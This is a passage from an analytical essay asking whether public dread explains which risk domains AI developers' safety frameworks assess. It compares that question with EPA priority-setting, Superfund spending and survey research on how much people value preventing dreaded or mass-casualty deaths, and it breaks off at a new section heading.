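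The decision on persuasion is also evidence against public pressure as a simple explanation for which risks get assessed. Polls later found that most Americans worried about AI's effect on politics, yet OpenAI had removed persuasion, the closest domain, from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts were divided over the revision. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to emerging threats such as autonomous replication, which had gained its own category but was no longer tracked.

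The law later brought manipulation back onto OpenAI's list. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its legal framework, which it said explains how its practices fit new requirements in California and the EU. Manipulation is one of the framework's four categories, but OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and doubts that testing a model before release is the best way to deal with the risk. Legal requirements can thus lead a company to list a risk without leading it to put much effort into assessing that risk.

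Laws can't explain the companies' original choice of domains, because the companies made that choice before the laws took effect. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and California's law took effect in 2026. The companies might still have feared lawsuits after a disaster, but neither gives liability as a reason for choosing a domain. Anthropic deliberately defines catastrophic risk without any statutory threshold and addresses the legal definitions in separate documents.

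National security institutions more visibly influenced the choice. OpenAI lists the US government among those whose feedback it uses, and it defines its highest biological threshold by comparison with pathogens in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. Governments had spent decades classifying biological weapons, so AI companies could use the same categories, experts and some of the tests. No comparable institution had a ready-made threshold for mass manipulation. This may be why biology was easier to include, although dread could have influenced the security institutions when they set their own priorities long ago.

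Real incidents explain changes in assessment effort better than they explain which domains get assessed. Slattery and colleagues noted that a public database held more than 3,000 cases in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm. No known mass-casualty biological attack has involved AI. A ranking based on past incidents would therefore put fraud and discrimination well above biological risks.

Cybersecurity is different, because OpenAI was tracking it before the break-in at Hugging Face and began strengthening its safeguards afterwards. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework, and it said the changes were not solely a response to the incident. It was also about to release Astra, a model with much greater cyber capabilities. After further tests, OpenAI placed the model at Critical, the framework's highest cyber level, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. The incident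 and the new capability came too close together for the dates to show which had more influence.

Commercial interest is another possible explanation. A developer loses few customers by refusing to help with biological weapons, while a strict limit on persuasion or on replacing workers would affect much of what customers pay for. Neither company gives this as a reason, though neither would be likely to. This explanation doesn't fit cybersecurity well, because programmers are important customers and safeguards against hacking can get in the way of their ordinary work.

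### Whether anyone has found fear at work

Developers' stated reasons for choosing which risks to assess contain almost no direct evidence of public influence. OpenAI says it chooses domains using its own research, academics, independent specialists, industry bodies, the US government and its partners, and legal and policy mandates. It doesn't list the public, although the public could have an indirect influence through the mandates. Anthropic (2026) keeps a history of changes to its policy and gives reasons for many of them. In March 2025, for instance, it added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The history doesn't mention polls or public alarm.

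A company's stated reasons are good evidence of how it justifies a decision, but weaker evidence of what led to it. A company would be reluctant to admit that it followed public fear. Its staff may also be unaware of how their feelings influenced them, since the students who read a warning about availability bias did no better at estimating deaths.

The timing adds to this doubt. OpenAI introduced its five criteria in 2025, but it had been tracking biological and cyber capabilities since 2023. It could have chosen those capabilities by intuition and written the criteria later to fit. But the criteria can't have been purely a justification for earlier choices, because when OpenAI adopted them, it also removed persuasion and demoted nuclear weapons.

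Four frameworks with similar lists of risks may amount to little more than one independent judgement, because companies copy one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria and that some of its reporting follows Anthropic's. If one influential group had chosen biology out of dread, the choice could have spread to companies whose staff never felt that dread.

Studies of experts don't settle the question either. The AI experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed were less worried about misuse than voters were, which is some evidence that experts respond less to frightening scenarios. But most of those experts don't write safety frameworks, and nobody seems to have asked the people who do to rate AI domains on the psychometric scales.

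### Whether attention follows the worst imaginable outcome

Some critics think frightening scenarios are already clearly influential. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI and found many bold but poorly supported claims about uncontrollable AI. They argue that attention should move from the worst possible consequences to how companies and institutions already use AI and to issues such as the concentration of power in a few firms.

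Their examples of political influence are the closest thing to direct evidence that alarming warnings matter. In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. The center also helped draft SB 1047, an unsuccessful Californian bill that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. These cases show that warnings from experts and campaigners reached politicians, but not that the wider public's dread did, or that the politicians would have chosen other domains without the warnings.

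Other examples are less convincing. Bareis and colleagues count the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but he has publicly dismissed such fears as a moral panic. Their review also includes only articles whose main subject was existential risk, so it can't show how much attention other AI risks were getting, and it doesn't cover budgets or testing programmes.

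Defenders of the frameworks can reply that any estimate of expected harm should include the worst outcome. Suppose AI-enabled fraud is certain to cause harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths, and an AI-enabled pandemic has a 1-in-5,000 chance of killing 10 million people. The pandemic will almost certainly not happen, but its expected harm is 2,000 deaths, twice that of the fraud. A critic who calls the focus on pandemics irrational would need to show that the probability is lower than this, or that assessment could do little to reduce the risk.

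This reply depends on having a credible probability. If the chance were 1 in 50,000, the expected harm would be 200 deaths and fraud would rank first. Bareis and colleagues argue that claims about existential risk can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged by their plausibility. If so, an assessor could justify almost any ranking by choosing a convenient probability. Their objection is much stronger against scenarios of sentient machines than against biological assistance, where testers can at least measure whether a model gives people useful help.

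The frameworks also follow the worst imaginable outcome less closely than the critics suggest. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons and autonomous replication off its tracked list, though both can end in outcomes as bad as those of the domains it kept. The critics have a better case against the exclusion of gradual harms. A fraud that cost 100 million people $2,000 each would cause $200 billion in losses, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But it could fail the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable if the losses mounted slowly and banks could reimburse the victims. A preference for preventing sudden disasters might explain that exclusion, since the harm would be severe enough to qualify.

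### What would separate dread from its rivals

An experiment could test whether dread influences the people who choose which domains to assess. Researchers could ask them to divide 100 days of testing among invented AI risks that have the same probability, the same number of possible deaths, and the same costs and benefits of testing, and that differ only in how dreadful the deaths would be. For example, one risk might involve death from a painful infection and another a quick death from an equipment failure. If the assessors gave more days to the infection, dread would be the likely reason.

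Public pressure needs a different test, because it could affect a budget without affecting any assessor's judgement. Companies and government institutes would have to disclose how many staff hours they spend on each domain every year. Researchers could look for times when public fear of one domain changed but the technology did not, such as after a successful film about rogue AI. If staff hours then rose in that domain alone, this would suggest that fear had an effect, especially if internal records mentioned newspaper coverage or letters from voters.

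A safe, cheap test for nuclear capabilities would also help check OpenAI's explanation, because it would make the nuclear risk easier to assess while dread of nuclear weapons stayed about the same. If OpenAI then returned nuclear weapons to its tracked list, that would support its explanation. If it did not, its explanation would look weaker, but dread would not explain the decision any better, since dread also predicts that nuclear weapons should be on the list.

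## Have regulators followed public fear before?

AI developers publish too little about their spending to compare it with public opinion. The comparison is easier for environmental regulation. In the 1980s, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked environmental problems by risk, then compared the ranking with the agency's priorities and with opinion polls. The priorities matched the polls better than they matched the ranking. This fits with Slovic's finding that people want stricter regulation of dreaded hazards, but several other explanations are possible, some unrelated to fear.

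### How the agency ranked its problems

The comparison appeared in EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987). About 75 career managers and experts from all the agency's programmes worked on it for around nine months. They divided environmental problems into 31 categories, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous-waste sites. Four groups ranked these, one by cancer risk, one by other health risks, one by damage to ecosystems, and one by "welfare" effects such as damage to materials and poor visibility. They did not combine the four rankings into one.

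Richard Morgenstern, who directed the agency's policy analysis, described the groups' method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). The groups did not consider how easily anyone could reduce a risk, what benefits came with it, or whether the law required the agency to act. They also ignored whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fair, so their ranking omits several of the features that make up dread risk and unknown risk. This makes it a useful contrast with public opinion. The groups judged only the risk that remained under existing controls, so a serious danger could rank low if the agency was already controlling it well.

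The cancer group had the best data of the four, but even its ranking depended heavily on judgement:

| Problem | Cancer rank | Estimated cases a year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | 1 (tied) | 5,000–20,000 | Exposure in homes |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | 1 (tied) | About 250 | Four substances, out of more than 20,000 |
| Pesticide residues on food | 3 | About 6,000 | Seven known carcinogens, extrapolated to 200 possible ones |
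| Toxic air pollutants | 6 | About 2,000 | 20 substances |
| Abandoned hazardous-waste sites | 8 | Just over 1,000 | 35 sites, extrapolated to about 25,000 |
| Active hazardous-waste sites | 13 | Probably under 100 | No national estimate |

Workers' exposure tied for first place, despite an estimate of only 250 cases, because the group assumed that thousands of unassessed chemicals would add many more. This assumption may well have been right, but it was an educated guess.

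The group ranked problems mainly by the number of cases in the whole population, not by the danger to the people most exposed. A waste site can put a few neighbours at very high risk and still add few cases to the national total.

### Comparing risk, effort and opinion

Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared its findings with Roper Organization polls conducted between 1984 and 1986. The table combines his comparison, from EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), with Morgenstern's account of where the agency directed its effort.

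| Problem | Experts' view of the risk | Public concern, rank out of 15 | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-waste sites | Medium to low | 1 | High |
| Water pollution | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | 2 | High |
| Chemical plant accidents | Accounts differ | 3 | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | 6 | Low |
| Pesticide residues on food | High | 7 | Low |
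| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10 | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | 15 | Low |

Ozone depletion was another high-risk problem that received little effort. Underground storage tanks and ordinary municipal waste sites received a lot of effort even though their risk was medium or low.

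Hazardous waste showed the clearest mismatch. In the polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. Allen pointed out that people hadn't chosen this risk, that polluted groundwater can stay polluted for a very long time, and that there was usually a company to blame. Nearly everyone was breathing polluted indoor air, but that risk wasn't dramatic in these ways.

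Chemical plant accidents, the closest thing on the list to a mass-casualty scenario, don't fit the pattern. The public ranked them third, shortly after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, yet Morgenstern listed accidental releases among the problems that received little effort. He also considered them relatively high-risk, whereas Allen reported that the task force had ranked them medium or low. If Morgenstern was right, the agency was neglecting a danger that worried both the experts and the public.

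The comparison is only suggestive evidence about dread, because Roper asked how serious people thought each problem was, not how much they dreaded it. The agency's work may also have influenced opinion, since a large clean-up programme draws attention to waste sites. Some of the low effort arose because the agency had no clear legal authority over indoor air, and other federal bodies were responsible for consumer products and safety at work.

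### What changed after the ranking

A new head of the agency, William Reilly, asked its outside scientific advisers to review the ranking. A committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers wrote the review, the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990). They praised the attempt but doubted many of the results. They wrote that the 31 problems were too broad for anyone to check the ranking rigorously, and that the list mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of people exposed to it. The list also omitted the loss of habitats and species.

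The advisers declined to repeat the ranking in the same form. They rated habitat destruction, species loss, ozone depletion and climate change as high-risk for ecosystems and human welfare, and oil spills and groundwater pollution as low-risk. For human health, they found the strongest evidence of high risk for outdoor air pollution, indoor pollution, drinking water and chemicals at work.

They mainly recommended that the agency direct its effort to wherever it could reduce risk the most, and that its plans and budget reflect this. They did not want it to ignore the public, whose perceptions, they wrote, included values such as justice and equity. They also gave a reason other than fear for acting on uncertain catastrophes. If a harm could be very serious and recovery very slow, early action is like an insurance premium, which can be worth paying before the evidence is complete.

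EPA Journal (1991) reported that Reilly used the release of *Reducing Risk* to start a national debate about whether science should set environmental priorities. His deputy, Henry Habicht, told Leslie Roberts of the journal *Science* to expect rapid evolution, not a revolution. But the agency could not move money freely. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, noted that the agency's authority came from about a dozen separate environmental laws, which left it little room to set priorities across its whole field.

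Hazardous waste remained a large part of the agency's work. Spending on Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned sites, grew from under $400 million in 1985 to over $1.4 billion in 1995, according to *Cleaning Up Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1996). Some of that growth came before 1990, so the figures can't show how the agency responded to its advisers, but spending had not fallen to match the ranking. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic attributed the size of the waste budget mainly to the public's belief that these sites were the country's worst environmental threat.

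### Decisions at individual waste sites

A comparison of 31 broad problems can't show what influenced any particular decision. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) analysed individual clean-up decisions at 130 Superfund sites. They tested whether efficiency, political factors or biases in risk perception best explained the level of cancer risk that regulators aimed for at each site and how much they spent per cancer case prevented.

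Political factors (such as voter turnout in the surrounding county) and regulators' biases largely explained the target risk levels. These biases included the availability heuristic and anchoring, in which people start from a number they have been given and adjust it too little. Politics also affected the cost per case of cancer, most strongly at the least efficient sites. So both public pressure and the regulators' own intuitions seem to have influenced the decisions, though the study did not measure dread among residents or regulators.

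Viscusi and Hamilton also found that regulators gave risks to people who might one day live at a site the same weight as risks to people already there. This isn't obviously a mistake, since an agency may want to keep land safe for future residents, but it should presumably allow for the chance that nobody will move in.

The money bought very little health protection at many sites. Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) studied 150 sites in *How costly is "clean"?* At most of them, they expected the clean-up to prevent less than 0.1 cases of cancer, at a cost of over $100 million per case prevented. Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* reports that people were living on only 14 of the sites. It also attributes some of the high cost to Congress, which required permanent clean-ups instead of containment in 1986 because it suspected the Reagan administration of favouring polluters. Distrust of the regulator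 may therefore have raised the cost as much as fear of the waste did.

Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper give a more favourable picture. Studying over 100 Superfund sites, they found that the agency weighed the cost of a cleanup against its permanence. At larger sites, it was willing to pay up to about $40 million more to burn contaminated soil than to contain it. They found little evidence that the social and economic make-up of the nearby community affected this trade-off. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different political influences and different decisions. Together they suggest that regulators paid attention to cost but followed targets that made little sense given the number of cancers they prevented.

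### What the tables of cost per life saved showed

Other critics compared regulations across government. In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, published a table of the cost per life saved of 44 proposed, rejected and final regulations. The figures ran from about $100,000 to $72 billion, the highest being for a limit on workers' exposure to formaldehyde. Rules on toxic chemicals were generally among the most expensive.

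Tammy Tengs and colleagues made a larger comparison in 1995, of more than 500 ways to save lives. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical treatment, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. Tengs and John Graham later calculated that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year for the same money by choosing the most cost-effective measures. Many readers took such figures as proof that fear of chemicals was causing deaths.

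In 1998 the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling criticized how Morrall had built his table. Many of the rules in it had never taken effect, so their costs were not evidence of what the government was spending. Morrall had also replaced some agencies' estimates of risk with much lower ones of his own. And he had discounted future deaths at 10% a year, which especially reduces the weight given to cancer deaths because cancer can take decades to develop.

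Discounted at 10% a year, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as 1/1.1^30, or about 0.057, of a death prevented today. A rule that costs $5 million for each cancer death it prevents 30 years from now would therefore appear in the table at about $87 million per death. A road safety rule with the same cost per death would stay at $5 million, because it prevents deaths without that delay.

Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman similarly objected to the figure of 60,000 lives because the government had never adopted most of the environmental measures behind it. Much of the apparent waste came from the choice of rules and the arithmetic, so the tables are poor evidence of how far public fear had distorted spending, though these objections don't show that all the rules were good value.

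### Explanations other than fear

The law explains part of the agency's mismatch. Morgenstern wrote that Congress set the agency detailed tasks with deadlines, and did not accept more urgent work as an excuse for missing a deadline. The Science Advisory Board recognised that public concern had helped to produce those laws. But a law stays in force after that concern has faded, so an agency can still be acting on public fears from ten years earlier.

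Some problems are also easier to reduce than others. *Unfinished Business* ranked problems by the size of their risks, not by how much good extra spending would do. Suppose one problem causes 5,000 deaths a year and another causes 500. If an extra $10 million would prevent 10 deaths from the larger problem and 50 from the smaller, the money is better spent on the smaller one. Morgenstern accepted this but still suspected that spending on the neglected problems would do more good, because the first measures against a problem are usually the most effective.

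Some risks may also have ranked low because the agency had already reduced them. It had worked hard on water pollution from factories and towns, so the remaining risk was fairly low, but cutting that work might have let the danger return. This defence is less convincing for hazardous waste, because Morgenstern noted that current risks there seemed low even without much past work.

The case for fairness came mostly from lawyers and activists. Donald Hornstein, a law professor, argued in 1992 that comparing total expected losses hides who bears them. A hundred deaths spread across a country count the same in such a comparison as a hundred in one poor neighbourhood. The 1994 book *Worst Things First?*, edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding, includes proposals to set priorities by environmental justice, the prevention of pollution at its source, or the chance to promote cleaner technology.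 People who held these views could favour cleaning up waste sites without overestimating how many cancers the sites caused.

The estimates may also have been wrong. Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) point out in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* that when data are poor, experts can disagree about the evidence as well as about how much risk is acceptable. In their example, the United States sets a separate limit for each pesticide in drinking water, based on evidence of toxicity and an analysis of costs and benefits, while the European Union applies a single very low limit to almost all of them. Policies can differ in this way even when public fear does not.

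### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is how to test whether an institution's priorities follow public fear. The institution could have assessors rank risk domains without considering dread or fairness, poll the public about the same domains, and compare both with the staff hours spent on each. It would also need to record what the law requires and how easily it can test each domain, because either could make staff hours differ from the assessors' ranking in a way that looks like the effect of fear. The environmental ranking came before most of this analysis, which is one reason its meaning is still open to dispute.

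Morgenstern's point about first steps probably also applies here. A few weeks of testing in a neglected domain may reveal more than a few extra weeks in a large existing programme. This argument is stronger for assessment than for clean-up, because a test can be worthwhile just by showing that a danger is small.

The main difference is that the environmental experts could start from measured exposures and estimated deaths, while most AI risk domains have no comparable data. These data were good enough to rank some of the environmental problems. Even the lowest estimate for radon, 5,000 cases a year, was well above the estimate for abandoned waste sites. In the earlier example of fraud and an AI-enabled pandemic, the ranking depended on the pandemic's probability, and assessors have no record of past AI-enabled pandemics from which to estimate it.

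Assessors of AI also have to consider that attackers, unlike radon, may switch to whichever method receives the least scrutiny. A critic who thinks public fear has pushed biological attack too far up the list therefore has a harder case to make than the critics of Superfund, who could count the people living near a waste site.

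## Do people value preventing a dreaded death more?

Polls and budgets can't show whether people overestimate a dreaded hazard or mind its deaths more than other deaths. Researchers can separate the two by telling people how many lives each option would save. Someone who knows the numbers and still gives up money, or other lives, to prevent the dreaded deaths is probably expressing a value. The extra amount they would give up is called the dread premium. In most studies, people have valued preventing a dreaded death between one and about three times as much as preventing another death. Studies have found even less support for catastrophe aversion, the preference for preventing many deaths in one event over the same number in separate events.

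### Payments and choices

Researchers can measure the premium by asking what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013), a review of British research, explains the arithmetic. If 100,000 people would pay an average of £20 each for a measure that lowers their chance of dying next year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. They therefore value preventing a death at £2 million. If they would pay £40 each for the same reduction in a more dreaded risk, they value preventing the dreaded death twice as much.

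People's answers depend too little on the size of the risk reduction. In a 1982 survey of 1,103 people in Britain, over a third of those willing to pay anything offered the same amount for a large reduction as for a small one. On average, they valued preventing a death at £2.21 million if a car safety feature lowered their yearly risk by 2 in 100,000, but at £1.21 million if it lowered the risk by 5 in 100,000. The first value is almost double the second, although the dread was no different. People who neglect probability would answer this way, so what people would pay to reduce a dreaded risk may reflect the feeling it evokes more than the number of deaths at stake.

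The other method avoids both money and tiny probabilities. Researchers describe two safety programmes that cost the same and save the same number of lives, and ask respondents which is better. They then reduce the number of lives the preferred programme saves until the respondent considers the two equally good. If a respondent considers preventing 10 rail deaths as good as preventing 20 road deaths, they value preventing a rail death twice as much.

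### Deaths on trains and roads

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground paid for research into whether it should value safety more highly than road planners did. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) reported the results in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*. In 1994 they brought together 30 groups of six to eight people who used both the Underground and cars. They asked each person to choose between a programme that would prevent 25–30 deaths in small Underground accidents over 25 years and one that would prevent the same number in small road accidents. Of the participants, 41% chose the Underground programme, 15% chose the road programme, and 44% thought them equally good.

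On average, participants valued preventing an Underground death 1.51 times as much as preventing a road death. Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed this premium entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility. Lack of control is part of dread risk, but the feeling of dread seems to have mattered less. Only 30% of participants agreed that the thought of being killed in an Underground accident was worse than the thought of being killed on the road.

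The researchers later decided that they had averaged the answers badly. Suppose half of a group thinks deaths of type X are twice as bad as deaths of type Y, and the other half thinks the opposite. The group has no overall preference, yet the mean ratio is (2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.25, whichever type comes first in the ratio. Jones-Lee and Spackman prefer to give each person's more valued option a score of 1 and the other a proportionate fraction, then compare the average scores. This method reduces the Underground premium from 1.51 to 1.16, which they consider effectively no premium. This may slightly understate the result. People who favoured the Underground programme outnumbered those who favoured the road programme by almost three to one, so the preference seems to have been common, though weak.

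Experts had expected a much larger premium. In 1994 British Rail valued preventing a death at £2 million in accidents where large numbers of people were at risk or had little control, which was 2.8 times the value used for roads. It set the figure by asking experienced decision-makers how much to add for dread, lack of control, catastrophic potential and three other factors.

When researchers put similar questions to 130 members of the public in 1998, they got the opposite result. People valued preventing a rail death only 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, the researchers repeated the study with 150 others. The ratio rose to 1.003, and to 1.157 among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train. The crash may explain the increase, but the second sample also included more regular rail users. Chilton,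 Covey and colleagues (2002) concluded that people's perceptions affected their priorities, though much less than the values used in public policy implied. In 2003 the rail industry adopted the road value for all its accidents.

### Separating dread from probability

Dread could raise the value people place on rail safety even if the ratio is near 1, because the low probability of dying in a train crash could lower that value by about as much. People tend to pay more to reduce a risk they are already heavily exposed to, and most are far less likely to die in a train crash than on the road.

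In *Dread risks*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) designed a study to measure the two effects separately. They told 157 people in England and Scotland the average risk of dying from various causes, and each person adjusted the figures to their own circumstances. Participants then chose which of two accidents should become slightly more likely. In the first round, the accidents were identified only by letters, so only their probabilities could influence the choice. In the second, participants knew the causes. The researchers increased the added risk of the chosen accident until the participant found both options equally bad.

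In an invented example, a woman in the first round considers an extra risk of 10 in 50 million from accident A as bad as an extra 100 in 50 million from the much rarer accident B, a ratio of 0.1. When she learns that A is a pedestrian accident and B a train crash, she considers an extra 10 from A as bad as an extra 20 from B, a ratio of 0.5. Her dread of the train crash relative to the pedestrian accident is 0.5/0.1, or 5. She still minds an extra unit of rail risk only half as much as an extra unit of pedestrian risk, because the low probability of a train crash more than offsets her dread of it.

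These are the study's results, as geometric means:

| Cause of death | Average yearly risk, per 50 million people | Dread relative to a pedestrian accident |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in the home | 2,000 | 0.81 |
| Car accident | 1,400 | 1.67 and 1.40 (two groups) |
| Pedestrian accident | 800 | 1.00 |
| Fire at home | 400 | 1.45 |
| Accident at a hazardous plant | 250 | 1.53 |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.88 |
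| Train accident | 40 | 8.65 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 5.80 |

Participants dreaded the two rarest causes in the table most, although they dreaded murder, the common comparison in the choices, even more. Chilton and colleagues combined these results with earlier estimates of what people would pay for safety. In this rough calculation, the predicted value of preventing a death was almost the same for rail and car, at about £1.3 million to £1.4 million, but dread made up 98% of the rail value and less than a fifth of the car value. They warn that the calculation used very few hazards and mixed data from different studies.

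The figure for train accidents also depends heavily on the type of average. The median was 3.1, while the arithmetic mean was 185 even after the researchers removed the four highest and four lowest answers. Chilton and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it treats "twice as bad" and "half as bad" as equal and opposite. We can probably conclude from this figure only that the dread effect is somewhere between three and nine.

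Some of the offsetting effect of probability looks like a mistake. Of the 145 people who gave usable answers, 112 followed some version of a rule that made the two accidents equally likely. If the risks started at 400 and 10 in 50 million, someone who followed the rule strictly would accept an extra 400 in 50 million from the rarer accident to avoid an extra 10 in 50 million from the more common one, even though the first adds 40 times as much to their chance of dying. Chilton and colleagues argue that the rule doesn't bias the measure of dread if a person uses it in both rounds, and 12 of the 13 people they interviewed afterwards described doing so. But the rule makes the low value people placed on preventing rare deaths harder to defend as a considered preference.

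An estimate of expected harm already includes probability, so a planner who also gave each death from a rare hazard less weight because the hazard was rare would count the low probability twice. The separate dread effect may therefore be more relevant than the total premium for ranking risks by expected harm, even though it is much less certain.

### Terrorism and mass shootings

In a survey published in 2009, the economist Kip Viscusi studied deaths closer to the mass-casualty scenarios of AI. A nationally representative sample of Americans repeatedly chose between preventing traffic deaths and preventing deaths from either terrorism or natural disasters. Respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as much as preventing a natural-disaster death, but about the same as preventing a traffic death, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values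 assigned to fatalities*.

Whether this counts as a dread premium depends on which deaths are compared with terrorism deaths. Viscusi thought dread and lack of control contributed to the difference between terrorism and natural disasters. Respondents may also have given natural disasters a low value because they felt some victims had chosen to live in dangerous places. Self-interest can't explain the whole difference, because people whose own risk from terrorism was small still valued preventing terrorism deaths much more than preventing natural disaster deaths. Terrorism deaths carried no premium over traffic deaths, but most people face a greater personal risk from traffic, which could have hidden one.

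Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, suggested that dread, ambiguity and lack of control might double the usual American value of preventing a death. The usual value averaged about $6.5 million and came mostly from workplace risks, which people may consider more voluntary than terrorism.

Dread alone doesn't explain every difference in how much people value preventing violent deaths. *Risk-Risk Tradeoffs for Mass Shootings and International Terrorism* (2021) found that respondents consistently put more weight on preventing deaths in mass shootings than deaths in international terrorist attacks, even though both kinds of attack cause traumatic injuries. Newswise reported that this was true even of people who thought international terrorism was the greater risk.

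### Cancer

Cancer studies have produced some of the largest premiums. Tekeşin and Ara (2014), in *Measuring the Value of Mortality Risk Reductions in Turkey*, had people in three regions choose between ways of reducing their risk of dying from lung cancer, other cancers, respiratory disease or traffic accidents. The premium for lung cancer over traffic accidents was 213%, meaning that people valued preventing a lung cancer death about three times as much as preventing a traffic death. In 1999, the UK Health and Safety Executive had argued for valuing the prevention of a cancer death at double the standard figure, an exception it made for no other cause of death.

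However, a cancer premium can't be read simply as a measure of dread. Jones-Lee and Spackman point out that people with cancer are usually ill for a long time before they die, and that respondents may not separate their aversion to the illness from that to the death. Cancer also often develops decades after exposure, which might lower what people would pay to prevent it.

Some studies compare cancer with less serious conditions. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, a systematic review, describes a Danish study in which people would pay more to keep their insurance cover for uterine cancer than for mild hypertension, diabetes in old age or a broken wrist. The review notes that the study did not control for severity, so people may have valued the cancer cover more because they considered cancer more serious, without any special dread of it.

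The same problem would arise with an AI-enabled pandemic. If people paid more to prevent deaths from a slow infection than from a sudden accident, they might be paying to avoid the weeks of suffering. An estimate of expected harm could include that suffering directly, and adding a dread premium would then count it twice.

### Who the victims are

In some rail studies, the victim's responsibility for the death affected valuations more than dread did. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, surveyed 1,033 people in Britain face to face and 1,957 online. The researchers compared the value of preventing various deaths with that of preventing the death of a responsible adult passenger in a train accident. Preventing the death of a drunk passenger who fell from a platform counted 0.33 times as much, and preventing the death of an adult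 who took a short cut across the tracks counted 0.41 times as much. For a child who took the same short cut, the figure was 0.70.

Suicide counted 0.34 times as much in these surveys, but a Swedish study found no such discount. In *Is prevention of suicide worth less?*, Vimefall, Persson and colleagues (2021) asked 1,038 people what they would pay to prevent suicides and traffic deaths. The researchers expected lower payments for suicide because it results at least partly from a person's own decision, but neither the payments nor the answers to direct questions supported this. The studies used different methods, and the Swedish one was an online survey, a format Jones-Lee and Spackman distrust. In a British online survey on rail injuries, over 20% of respondents gave answers implying that an injury with no hospital visit was worse than one with a night in hospital and a longer recovery.

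Friedman (2014) asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs, and used their answers to measure how they saw each risk on nine dimensions. He argues that their priorities depended mainly on which victims they thought deserved more protection and where they thought government should intervene, and less on misjudging the dangers.

This could matter for AI because people exposed to a biological attack did nothing to cause it, whereas some respondents might blame a fraud victim for being careless. But most victims of discrimination or a power grid failure are blameless too, so giving more weight to harms with blameless victims would favor many domains besides the most dreaded ones.

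### Many deaths in one event

Catastrophe aversion needs to be tested separately from dread, because a single murder can be dreadful and a large accident can involve quick, ordinary deaths. Planners sometimes express this aversion with a formula in which an accident that kills N people has a social cost proportional to N^k. If k is 1, ten deaths in one accident are as bad as ten separate deaths. If k is 1.25, they are about 1.8 times as bad, because 10^1.25 is nearly 18.

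In a 1984 article, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that planners should give up such formulas, because the number of people killed is a poor guide to an accident's effect on society. Three Mile Island had probably killed nobody, but its signal value was high. The researchers proposed that planners instead work out what might follow from an accident, such as new regulations or the loss of an industry. Those consequences belong in an estimate of expected harm, but counting them doesn't require believing that a death matters more when others die at the same time.

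When researchers have asked people directly, most have rejected the idea that deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. In the 1994 Underground study, which asked about 25–30 deaths, 67% disagreed with this idea and 20% agreed. Given a choice of programmes, 46% preferred to prevent the small accidents and 23% the large ones. With the revised averaging method, a death in a large accident counted 0.79 times as much as one in a small accident, the reverse of catastrophe aversion.

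Doubts about the programmes may explain part of that result. Some participants thought that spending money to prevent large accidents would do little good because the causes were unique and hard to predict, so they may not have accepted the researchers' assumption that both programmes would save the same number of lives. The later surveys by Covey and colleagues found a slight preference in the other direction. A death in a large collision caused by a signal failure counted 1.18 times as much as a death in a single-fatality train accident, and a death in a large tunnel fire counted 1.11 times as much.

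Rheinberger (2010) noted in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* that many government agencies gave extra weight to large accidents because they assumed society wanted them to. In his two experiments, lay people and hazard specialists judged accident risks that could kill between 1 and 100 people. Neither group gave extra weight to the rare, large accidents.

The evidence against catastrophe aversion is therefore fairly consistent for accidents that kill up to about 100 people. It may not apply to an event that kills 10,000, which could overwhelm hospitals or bring down a government, and it is even less likely to apply to human extinction, which would also prevent all future lives. People might have good reasons to treat such events differently, but these experiments covered neither events of that size nor AI.

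### How large the premium would have to be

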